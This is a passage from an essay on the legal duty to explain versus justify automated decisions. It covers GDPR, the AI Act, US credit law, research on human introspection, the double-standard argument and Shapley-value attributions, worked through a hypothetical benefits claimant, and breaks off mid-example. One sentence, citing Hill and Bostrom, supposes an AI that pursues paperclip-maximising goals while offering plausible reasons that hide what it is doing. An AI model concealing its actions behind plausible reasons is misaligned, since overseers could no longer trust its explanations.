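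American law generally bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the Supreme Court made an exception after two jurors reported that a third had argued that the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican. The Court held that a trial court must be able to consider such evidence if a juror clearly relied on a racial stereotype to convict. The trial evidence may have justified a conviction, but the complaint was about the basis of the verdict.

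One American rule requires an explanation but, at first, hardly any justification. Lawyers can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their race. If the other side gives grounds for suspecting racial discrimination, the lawyer must say why he removed the person. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had removed a man for his long, unkempt hair and his beard. The Supreme Court held that the reason given at this step need not be persuasive, or even plausible. The judge then decides whether it was the real reason. Because the rule is only meant to find out whether race was the reason, a lawyer can satisfy it with a real reason that would be hard to defend, such as long hair.

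Courts have also accepted unexplained software scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the risk-assessment software COMPAS when sentencing, although the company that made it kept the formula secret. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the judge had a separate rationale for the sentence. So the defendant, Eric Loomis, received a justification for his sentence but no explanation of how the software had arrived at his score.

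### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and gives people more information about automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Ms A's agency would need such a law, with safeguards for her rights. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences of the processing. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own.

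Tajouri and colleagues consider Article 22 a narrow protection because fully automated decisions are rare. A case about the German credit agency SCHUFA tested how narrow it is. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency gave only a rough outline, arguing that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling blurs the difference between a score and a verdict, but for a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain would fall on the bank alone, even though only SCHUFA has the necessary information.

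The Court still had to settle what "meaningful information" includes. Górski says that an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court had considered it enough to give the weights a system assigns to factors across all cases. The advocate general in the SCHUFA case also wanted the reasons for the particular result.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) largely answered this. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far a change in their data would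 have led to a different result.

If a company says that the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't give trade secrets priority in every case.

The words "actually applied" make this a duty to give a faithful explanation. A company that rejects people for living in a particular district could satisfy it by saying so in plain language, without also arguing that the district is a good reason. But the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate and relevant to the purpose, and under Article 5 the company must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Ms A could use an honest explanation to start a complaint, in which the agency would have to defend its use of her data.

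EU law comes closest to requiring a fixed rule when it governs how air passengers are screened. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that officials must set the screening criteria in advance, which rules out self-learning software that changes them without human review. The Court was also concerned that nobody might be able to say why such software had flagged a passenger, who would then have no effective way to challenge the result in court. Fixed criteria at least make it possible to deduce whether a passenger meets them. A person must still check each match before the authorities act on it.

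### A right with an uncertain starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to explanation, which Górski notes the legislators added late in the drafting. It covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

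Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this article covers a decision that an official makes with the system's help. Describing the system's role is plainly explanation, but the "main elements of the decision" could be read more widely. If the agency based its cut on the finding that Ms A lives with a partner, then that finding and the rule that makes it relevant are surely main elements. The agency would have to state these grounds, though the article doesn't clearly require it to prove them.

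It is unclear when people can start using this right. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three sections of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on the face of the text that article has applied since 2 August 2026.

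Article 86 applies to "high-risk" systems, but the article that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank or agency could therefore argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The amended Article 111 poses a bigger problem because, read literally, it exempts high-risk systems already in service before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

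Ms A could reply that legislators would have listed Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it, and that the simple duty it imposes doesn't depend on the late technical standards that prompted the delay. This is a fair answer to the first difficulty but helps much less with the second, because Article 111 concerns the whole Act. Her agency could well claim that it owes her nothing under Article 86 before 2030, and she would then do better to rely on the GDPR.

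### The age of a car

For decades, American lenders have had to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, entitle a rejected applicant to a statement of the principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its minimum score or internal standards, so Ms A's "you scored 0.87" would not be enough.

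The official commentary on Regulation B explains how a lender that uses a scoring system can pick out the reasons. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who passed, or for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence against an average of 25, 5 for the age of his car against 12, and 30 for savings against 35. The shortfalls are 15, 7 and 5, so the lender lists residence first and the car second.

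The commentary requires the reasons to be the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short. A lender that scored the age of the applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. This is a clear example of a law that requires the lender's letter to explain the decision but not to justify it.

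Lenders must justify some of the factors they use, but more to regulators and courts than to the applicant. For example, Regulation B lets a scoring system use an applicant's age only if the system is statistically sound, and even then it must not count old age against the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules against many lenders, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 about complex algorithms. It said that a lender can't justify vague reasons by claiming its model is too complicated to understand, and that ticking the closest reason on a sample form isn't enough if it doesn't describe the real one. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders may expect less enforcement as a result, but the withdrawal didn't repeal the duty to give specific reasons, which is in the regulation itself.

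### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that make or influence important decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it.

The 2024 law would have required companies to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version the state senate passed, is more modest. It requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it, within 30 days. The company must also tell the person how to find out which types of personal data it used and where they came from. It can withhold trade secrets but must say that it is doing so.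 Lenders don't need to send a second notice if the one they already send under Regulation B also meets Colorado's requirements.

That is a duty to explain, and it requires fairly little. A statement such as "We used a model to assess your household, and its result led us to cut your payment" might be enough, although the state's attorney general is supposed to adopt more detailed rules by 1 January 2027.

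People who get an adverse decision can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to override the decision, must look at the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. In Ms A's case, that evidence would include her lease and the housing register. A reviewer who upheld the cut after reading them would have a justification, or would at least have had to look for one. But the bill's definition of the review doesn't require the reviewer to give her this justification in writing.

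The bill covers public benefits but excludes certain activities related to fraud prevention, and an agency might argue that checking for undeclared partners is one of them. People also can't sue to enforce the new duties. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces them but must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation if that seems possible.

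### Whether credit law already requires justification

The strongest argument that European law already requires a justification concerns loans. Member states must apply the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The duty applies whenever automated processing is "involved", so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result.

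Górski argues that the explanation must include a legal justification, which connects the facts of the case to the relevant law and contract terms through a logical argument. His reason is that the right to an explanation is meant to let borrowers challenge the decision, and a list of weights alone gives them no reasoning to dispute. He compares the lender to a judge who consults an expert. Under Polish law, the judge is not bound by the expert's opinion and can't justify a judgment merely by reporting that the expert decided.

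He also cites guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that the EU's data protection authorities endorse. The guidelines advise companies to say which categories of data they use, why they consider them pertinent, and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision. Although guidelines don't have the force of a statute, these are good evidence for his reading, because explaining why a factor is pertinent gives a reason for using it.

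His argument from the wording of Article 18(8) is less convincing. He takes "significance" and "effects" to require more than a description of the system's logic. But a lender can tell a borrower that his income reduced his score by a third, and that the score decided the matter, without defending either fact.

Górski's other test, that the borrower should get knowledge he can act on, doesn't lead to justification either. "You would have got the loan with another 200 euros a month" is useful advice, but it doesn't show that the threshold is reasonable. And a sound justification may give the borrower nothing he can act on, for instance when his income is too low for any loan of that size.

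Tajouri and colleagues read European law the opposite way, finding no explicit requirement of justification in the GDPR. They note that the AI Act uses the language of accountability, which in law is closely related to justification, but never describes any duty as a duty to justify a decision. They call this a gap, or at least an ambiguity.

They are probably right about what a person can demand in the first letter. But the law also sets standards for the decision itself. Under Article 18(3) of the directive, a lender must assess creditworthiness using information about the consumer's finances that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate. A lender that counted an applicant's choice of friends against him could describe this clearly and still break the rule. If the applicant took the matter to a regulator or a court, the lender would have to defend its use of that information.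 So credit law requires justification, although Article 18(8) doesn't clearly entitle every rejected applicant to receive it.

Górski suggests that a large language model could write the justifications, using the facts of the case and the output of technical explanation tools, with logical rules to guard against false statements. This would be risky if the lender sent such a justification in place of an explanation, because *Dun & Bradstreet* requires the lender to explain the principles actually applied. A well-argued letter about the borrower's debts wouldn't comply if the system had rejected him because of his address.

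Nobody has a right to a loan, which is another reason to doubt that the directive requires a justification for every refusal. The directive forbids lending unless the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the terms, but it doesn't oblige a bank to lend to everyone who passes. A bank may turn down a good borrower because it has lent enough that month. Under Ms A's scheme, by contrast, a claimant who meets the conditions is entitled to the money, and the agency needs a ground for taking it away.

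The credit rule also depends on whether a borrower is likely to repay. A score is direct evidence of that, and an assessment isn't necessarily wrong just because the borrower would have repaid. Ms A's rule depends on whether she lives with a partner, so her agency can't satisfy it by showing that she probably does, unless the law also allows it to treat a probability of 0.87 as proof.

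## Human reasons and the charge of a double standard

A company that has to explain the principles it actually applied can at least look for them in its software, while an official explaining why she refused a claim has only her memory and her notes. If people often don't know why they decided as they did, an official's stated reasons may reveal the basis of a verdict no better than a model's output does, and it looks unfair to expect more of the software. Several philosophers have made this charge of a double standard, relying largely on psychologists' experiments.

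### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly.

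In another of their experiments, which was closer to a verdict about a person, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating and said this had made them like him less. In fact, they found his accent irritating because they disliked him. An official could make the same mistake about a claimant. She might believe she doubts him because his answers were vague, when they seemed vague to her only because she already disliked him.

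People also report influences that had no effect. In a third experiment, 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the excerpt, but 86 per cent of those who read the passage said it had increased the excerpt's impact. Students whose version lacked the passage predicted almost exactly the same effect.

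Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were relying on a shared theory about what moves readers. On their account, people can't observe what caused their decisions, so they judge which causes would be plausible. They are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An official who refused a claim because the claimant's savings were over the limit would therefore probably say so. She would be much less likely to notice that their accent had also influenced her.

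The psychologists admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted which influences would matter no better than the participants did. Their experiments show that people can be badly mistaken about why they decided something, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary life.

### What the shoppers may have known

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might know that she compared the four pairs and chose the one with the finest weave, without knowing that its position made the weave look finer.

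If so, she reported her motivating reason correctly, even though all four pairs had the same weave. Position was never a consideration for her. The experiment shows that her answer left out an important part of the explanation, but not that she was wrong about her reason. This distinction does little to help a claimant whose evidence seemed thin to an official because of his accent, since the official's honest answer would leave out the accent's influence, which is what he most needs to know.

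More recent experiments also suggest that people understand their own choices better than earlier work implied. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In the main task, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from their choices.

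The reports were quite accurate. The correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without such participants were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were much worse at reporting which shortcuts they had used to choose, though they did better than chance.

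Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out a participant's weights after seeing all of that participant's choices. These observers were less accurate than the participants, which counts against the claim that people have no better access to their own decisions than an outsider with a good theory. Morris and colleagues think that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge partly because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40 per cent of the participants in the new study did.

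These participants were choosing for themselves, not judging other people, and the researchers asked them only about the nine attributes they had been given. An official who works through a file of listed facts may well be able to say which ones counted most. But the stocking experiment concerned an influence that nobody would have listed, and the newer studies didn't test for influences of that kind.

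### Explaining a choice one never made

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. With their colleagues, they showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

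According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent were still unnoticed when the experiment ended. Some cited features that only the swapped face had. Researchers call this choice blindness, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications in areas including consumer preferences and moral decisions.

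*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the reasons people gave for real choices did not differ significantly from those they gave for swapped ones in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. If that holds for official letters, Ms A can't tell from the style of a letter whether its reasons have anything to do with the decision.

But people may notice more than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with 64 participants and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Each participant made 30 choices, and the computer swapped eight of them. Pupils widened more after swaps, whether or not the participant mentioned the swap. Participants also failed to report swaps they had noticed. The researchers conclude that people keep quiet because they feel unsure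 or socially awkward, and that they are less ignorant of their own choices than the earlier experiments suggested.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. A widening pupil shows that a person registered something, but not that they knew what it was, and some comparisons involved very few people. In the first experiment, only 11 participants contributed trials in which they never reported the swap. Even if their account is right, it isn't entirely reassuring, because it means many participants knew or suspected that they were holding the wrong photograph and still produced a fluent defence of it. That would be a failure of candour rather than self-knowledge, but the two would look the same to someone reading the reasons.

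The choices in most of these experiments had no consequences. An official who had spent two hours on a claim before granting it would presumably notice if her decision were recorded in the file as a refusal.

### Parole before lunch

A well-known study seems to show that the time since a judge's last break influences rulings, though no judge would put that in writing as a reason. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges on prisoners' applications, mostly for parole. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time. By the end, this had fallen to nearly zero, and after a break for food it went back up to about 65 per cent.

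Critics soon questioned whether hunger or tiredness was responsible. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they lost more often anyway. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner noted that favourable rulings also took longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly hear short ones then, and most of those will be refusals. His simulations suggested that this could produce a good part of the pattern.

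If the critics are right, the break affected when the judges heard a case more than how they decided it, and their stated reasons may have been accurate. The war crimes experiment with American judges is better evidence of a hidden influence, because the researchers varied the defendant's characteristics.

### What having to give reasons does

Even an inaccurate reason can affect later decisions, and people who expect to give reasons may decide differently from the start. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and found that having to justify a judgement made people more careful and self-critical only under fairly specific conditions. People had to know that they would need to justify the judgement before they made up their minds. Their audience had to be well informed and interested in accuracy, and people had to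 be unaware of what the audience wanted to hear. It also helped if the audience asked how they had reached the judgement and not just whether it turned out well.

Without those conditions, people tended to take the easier course of moving towards the audience's opinion if they knew it, or looking for arguments in their own defence if they had already committed themselves. An official who knows that her manager wants savings will therefore find reasons for cutting Ms A's payment. If she doesn't learn that she must justify the cut until Ms A appeals, she will probably look for evidence that she was right. She is more likely to think carefully if she knows from the start that an independent tribunal may question her.

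More effort isn't always an improvement either. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people who expected to justify themselves paid more attention to irrelevant information because they were trying to consider everything. In the war crimes experiment, writing reasons didn't prevent the hidden influence, but there was no comparison group of judges who decided without writing, so the judges might have done worse if they hadn't written reasons.

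Having to give reasons may also hamper experts. An experienced inspector may sense that something is wrong in a household without being able to say what. If she must always give reasons that outsiders can follow, she may stop acting on such impressions. That would be a loss if her impressions are usually right and a gain if they are mostly prejudice, and she may not be able to tell which.

### Living up to a stated reason

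Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that a person who gives a reason often commits herself to thinking and acting like someone who has that reason, as well as describing her own mind. Other people will criticise her if she doesn't follow through. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, then hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. Her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her only on some days. To avoid such criticism, she will try to apply the reason she gave, so it may start to influence her decisions even if it had no influence on the first one.

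This is close to the commitment Schauer described, but Peters adds the psychological claim that people tend to keep it. He cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants later chose again between the same two faces, those who had defended the swapped face kept choosing it. In a study of political opinions, researchers tricked people into believing they had taken the opposite view on a policy. Many accepted this, and their opinions were still different a week later, especially if they had argued for the new view.

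So people do live up to the reasons they have stated, though in these experiments they were living up to a mistake. An official who invents a respectable reason for refusing a claimant she dislikes may go on to apply it sincerely to everyone. This would make her more consistent and predictable, but it wouldn't make the reason a good one or help the first claimant.

Peters also argues that if stated reasons were generally unreliable, people would constantly accuse one another of inconsistency, and they don't. This is plausible among colleagues who see each other's decisions every day, but less so among people who see only the decision about themselves. If an official tells every refused claimant that their documents were incomplete, but overlooks missing documents when she likes the claimant, the people she refuses won't notice unless somebody compares the files. Peters himself expects the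 effect to be strongest where others check a person's decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people set the standard for automated decisions too high because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument along these lines:

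1. AI systems whose workings are opaque are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, people are mistaken to demand that such systems be more transparent.
3. Therefore, people are mistaken to demand that such systems be more transparent.

The case for the first premise is that people often make up their reasons after deciding and rely on hunches they can't explain. The case for the second is that society still lets people decide important matters, so that degree of transparency must be good enough.

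Zerilli and colleagues still want systems to be explained, but with the kind of explanations people give one another, which describe behaviour in terms of beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In Ms A's case, the agency might tell her that the system treated the second adult at her address as a sign of a partner. It wouldn't need to show her the weights or the code.

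They seem to be right that people overestimate how well they understand human deciders. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The average rating was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among participants who first had to explain the process in detail, the averages were only 3.22 and 3.03. The researchers found similar patterns for recruiters and radiologists. They think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does much the same.

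This helps explain why people might apply a double standard, but it doesn't settle which standard is right. People who discover they don't understand judges could ask less of algorithms or more of judges. Bonezzi and colleagues warn against holding algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate humans. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, replies that much depends on whether the algorithm is more accurate, which needs clear evidence in each field. Ms A's agency hasn't compared its model's accuracy with an inspector's.

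### Are people at least as opaque?

Peters rejects the first premise because a person's stated reasons can shape her later decisions, while an explanation program usually has no effect on the model it explains. In his example, a model that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend relies on ethnicity, but a second program, built to explain its outputs, attributes them to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation is false and will remain false until a programmer corrects it. A person who gave age as her reason, however, might start basing her later decisions on age.

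She might also go on relying on ethnicity and use age as a cover. Peters accepts that people don't always regulate themselves, and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. That is enough to refute the view that they never are, but not to show that the benefits official who decides a particular case is more transparent than the model that would have replaced her. Peters also had in mind systems in which one program decides and another explains. A language model that writes out reasons before its answer is different, because the words it has already written can affect what it writes next.

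Software is much easier to examine than a person in one respect, because the agency can rerun its model with a single input changed. In the simplified model with two entries, removing the second adult at Ms A's address lowers her total from 1.9 to 0.7 and her probability to about 0.67, well below the threshold. The agency can therefore tell her that she would have kept her money if nobody else had been registered at her address.

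A judge can't forget a case and decide it again with the defendant's nationality changed, so she can only guess how she would have ruled. Researchers can vary the defendant's nationality across many judges, but they learn the average effect and still can't tell what decided one defendant's case.

Rerunning a model has limits as well. Even if Ms A's score stayed the same when the agency changed her nationality in the model's input, her district could still have affected the score as a substitute for nationality. The test also doesn't justify giving a second adult so much weight. And it helps Ms A only if somebody with access to the model runs the test and tells her the result.

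People and models are transparent in different ways, so it is misleading to ask which is more transparent overall. A model's designers can find out which inputs changed its output far more reliably than an official can find out what influenced her. But an official can say what she considered a reason to refuse, and someone can ask her to apply that reason to the next case. The first premise is therefore true of transparency about what influenced a decision, but doubtful for transparency about the reasons given for it.

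### Is the human standard enough?

Hill grants the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. He argues that even if human thought is opaque, it is opaque in much the same way in everyone, changes slowly, and is relatively safe. AI systems are much more varied, develop quickly, and may reach decisions that no human would. His example is Nick Bostrom's fear of an AI that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. Such a system would be more dangerous if it could offer plausible reasons, because those reasons would hide what it was doing.

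Hill's everyday example is discrimination. Officials are prejudiced in familiar ways, so lawyers know what to look for. A model might disadvantage people through a combination of registration dates and bank codes that nobody thought to check. Zerilli and colleagues reply that bias isn't unique to machines, but this doesn't answer Hill's worry that machines will produce new forms of bias and conceal it in new ways.

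How far this applies depends on the system. A two-entry formula that an agency has used unchanged for ten years is probably more predictable than the agency's staff. Hill's argument also supports testing at least as much as explanation. If the danger is an unfamiliar kind of fault, running a model on thousands of old files may reveal more than any letter to Ms A. Uniformity can also be a disadvantage. An appeal won't help Ms A if every official shares the same prejudice, or if the agency runs the same model again and gets the same score.

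Another reason to treat software differently is that it can break in ways people don't. Suppose a driverless car brakes sharply on an empty road because of a faulty sensor. An explanation in terms of aims and beliefs would be that the car "saw" an obstacle and wanted to avoid it, but investigators need to know about the sensor. Ms A would have the same problem if a programming error had copied her neighbour's bank details into her file. The explanation that the system took a shared account as a sign of a partner would be correct but incomplete, and she would need somebody to look at the code.

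A model that works exactly as planned may still contain a choice that people need to examine. The healthcare algorithm wasn't malfunctioning, but it predicted medical spending rather than need for care. Telling a patient that it predicted she would need little care would have concealed that choice.

People also have a right to privacy that software lacks. An agency shouldn't search an official's diary for signs of prejudice each time she refuses a claim, but it wrongs nobody by inspecting its own model. So the lower standard for people may partly reflect limits on what we can fairly ask them to reveal, rather than a judgement that their reasons are transparent enough.

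### Consideration owed to the person

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl make another argument in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), published in *Philosophical Studies*: decision-makers owe due consideration to the people they decide about. This involves duties about what to find out and think about, as well as how to act, and relying on an opaque system can violate those duties.

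In Ms A's case, the official who approves the cut sees the number 0.87 but not what produced it. He can't tell whether it depends on a bank account she shares with a boyfriend or on her lodger's registration, so he can't ask whether those facts are relevant to the rule or whether he ought to know something else. However conscientious he is, he hasn't really considered her case.

Such a duty also suggests an answer to the charge of a double standard, because it applies to the official whether he relies on software or on a colleague. If a colleague told him, "I just have a feeling about this one," and he cut the payment for that reason, he would be failing Ms A in the same way. An official who reads the file himself may not know everything that influenced him, but the duty doesn't require him to. It requires him to attend to the relevant facts, and he can still ask whether the other adult is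 a lodger and keep paying Ms A if she is entitled to the money.

A defender of opaque systems could reply that doctors who rely on blood tests still consider their patients. But a good doctor knows what the test measures, how often it is wrong, and what else could cause a positive result. With comparable knowledge of the model, the official could give Ms A's case proper consideration even if he couldn't follow the computation. He would know that lodgers often cause false alarms, and would check whether she had one. The duty therefore doesn't rule out all opaque models, but the agency still breached it in her case.

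### What people can live up to

The second premise also assumes that society is satisfied with whatever reasons individuals give, which is false for many important decisions. Peters discusses the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who points out that people often make decisions within institutions whose norms and checks can make up for individual weaknesses. A judge hears both sides, usually in public, and a higher court can overturn her decision. These arrangements make sense only if people don't simply trust her account of her own mind. An agency that replaces an official with a model and also removes the hearing and the appeal can't defend the change by saying that the official was opaque too.

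If giving reasons means reporting completely and accurately what caused a decision, people often fail to do it. Nobody could reasonably require every official to detect the effect of an accent or of the order in which she read the files. But evidence from Morris and colleagues suggests that she can often report which of the listed facts mattered most to her, so it is fair to expect an honest attempt.

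But a person can meet a different demand without knowing her own mind especially well. She can give a consideration she is prepared to defend, apply it to the next similar case, and change the verdict if the consideration turns out to be false. This is a real standard because people can fail it and others can tell when they do. If the official tells Ms A that she lost the single rate because she lives with a partner, and Ms A produces the lodger's contract, the official has to find another ground or restore the payment, whether or not the official was tired that afternoon.

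## What explanations produced by AI systems report

An official can say what she took to be a reason for cutting Ms A's payment. The agency's model produces only a number, so the agency needs another way to find out how the number was produced. Researchers have built several tools for this, and language models can also write out reasons. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reports the process that produced the output.

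### Dividing up the 0.87

Feature attribution divides a score among its inputs. The best-known method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where people use it to split a shared cost. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice and Bob share a ride that costs $20. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15, because his passenger rating is worse, and adding Alice costs $5. Alice's Shapley value is the average of what she adds in the two orders, (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50, and Bob's is $12.50.

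Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this idea to models under the name SHAP. The entries in a person's file take the place of the passengers, and SHAP divides among them the difference between her score and a base score, normally the model's average. In the example here, which uses the simplified model with two entries, the base is instead the score of a claimant with neither entry, 0.31, to keep the arithmetic short.

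- If the shared bank account comes first, it raises the score from 0.31 to 0.67, and the second adult then raises it to 0.87.
- If the second adult comes first, he raises the score from 0.31 to 0.60, and the account then raises it to 0.87.

The account adds 0.36 in one order and 0.27 in the other, an average of about 0.31. The second adult adds 0.20 and 0.29, an average of about 0.25. Adding these averages to the base of 0.31 gives 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.25 = 0.87.

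For n entries, the Shapley value of entry i is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

S is a set of entries that doesn't include i, s is its size, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only the entries in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the entries in S come before i. The sum covers every such set. Because 20 entries form more than a million sets, programs usually estimate the values. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of adding up contributions has three properties: the parts sum to the score, a missing entry gets nothing, and an entry's share never falls when the model changes to give that entry more effect.

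Now suppose that the agency's real model uses other records, and that Ms A has her own bank account. The agency might send her this breakdown:

| Item | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Average score for all claimants | 0.30 |
| Two names on a bill | +0.25 |
| Electricity use | +0.20 |
| Shared deliveries | +0.17 |
| Separate bank account | −0.05 |
| Ms A's score | 0.87 |

This would be useful to her. If her lodger's name is on the bill, and he uses electricity and orders parcels, all three entries that raised her score have the same innocent explanation, and she knows to send the agency his contract. But the breakdown contains no argument that high electricity use is evidence of a partner rather than just a second person.

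A Shapley value is also easy to misread, because it averages an entry's effect over many orderings and may differ from the effect of removing that entry from the actual file. In the two-entry model, the second adult's share is 0.25, but removing that entry lowers the score by only 0.20. So Ms A could be wrong if she subtracted 0.17 from 0.87 and concluded that without the shared deliveries she would have scored 0.70 and kept her money.

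The shares also depend on the base. If the two-entry calculation starts from a claimant who already has a second adult at her address, the base is 0.60, the second adult contributes nothing, and the account contributes 0.27. Neither breakdown is mistaken, since one compares Ms A with people who live alone and the other with people who don't. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the choice of v, the function that scores incomplete sets of entries, substantially affects the results. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that the game being solved doesn't match what people want from an explanation.

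Sometimes the result is plainly misleading. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives cases in which SHAP assigns zero to a feature that matters to the prediction. An invented model shows how this can happen. It gives a score of 0.87 to every claimant with two names on a bill, and gives everyone else 0.96 if their electricity use is high and 0.60 if it is low. Suppose that half the claimants have two names on a bill, half have high electricity use, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 0.825.

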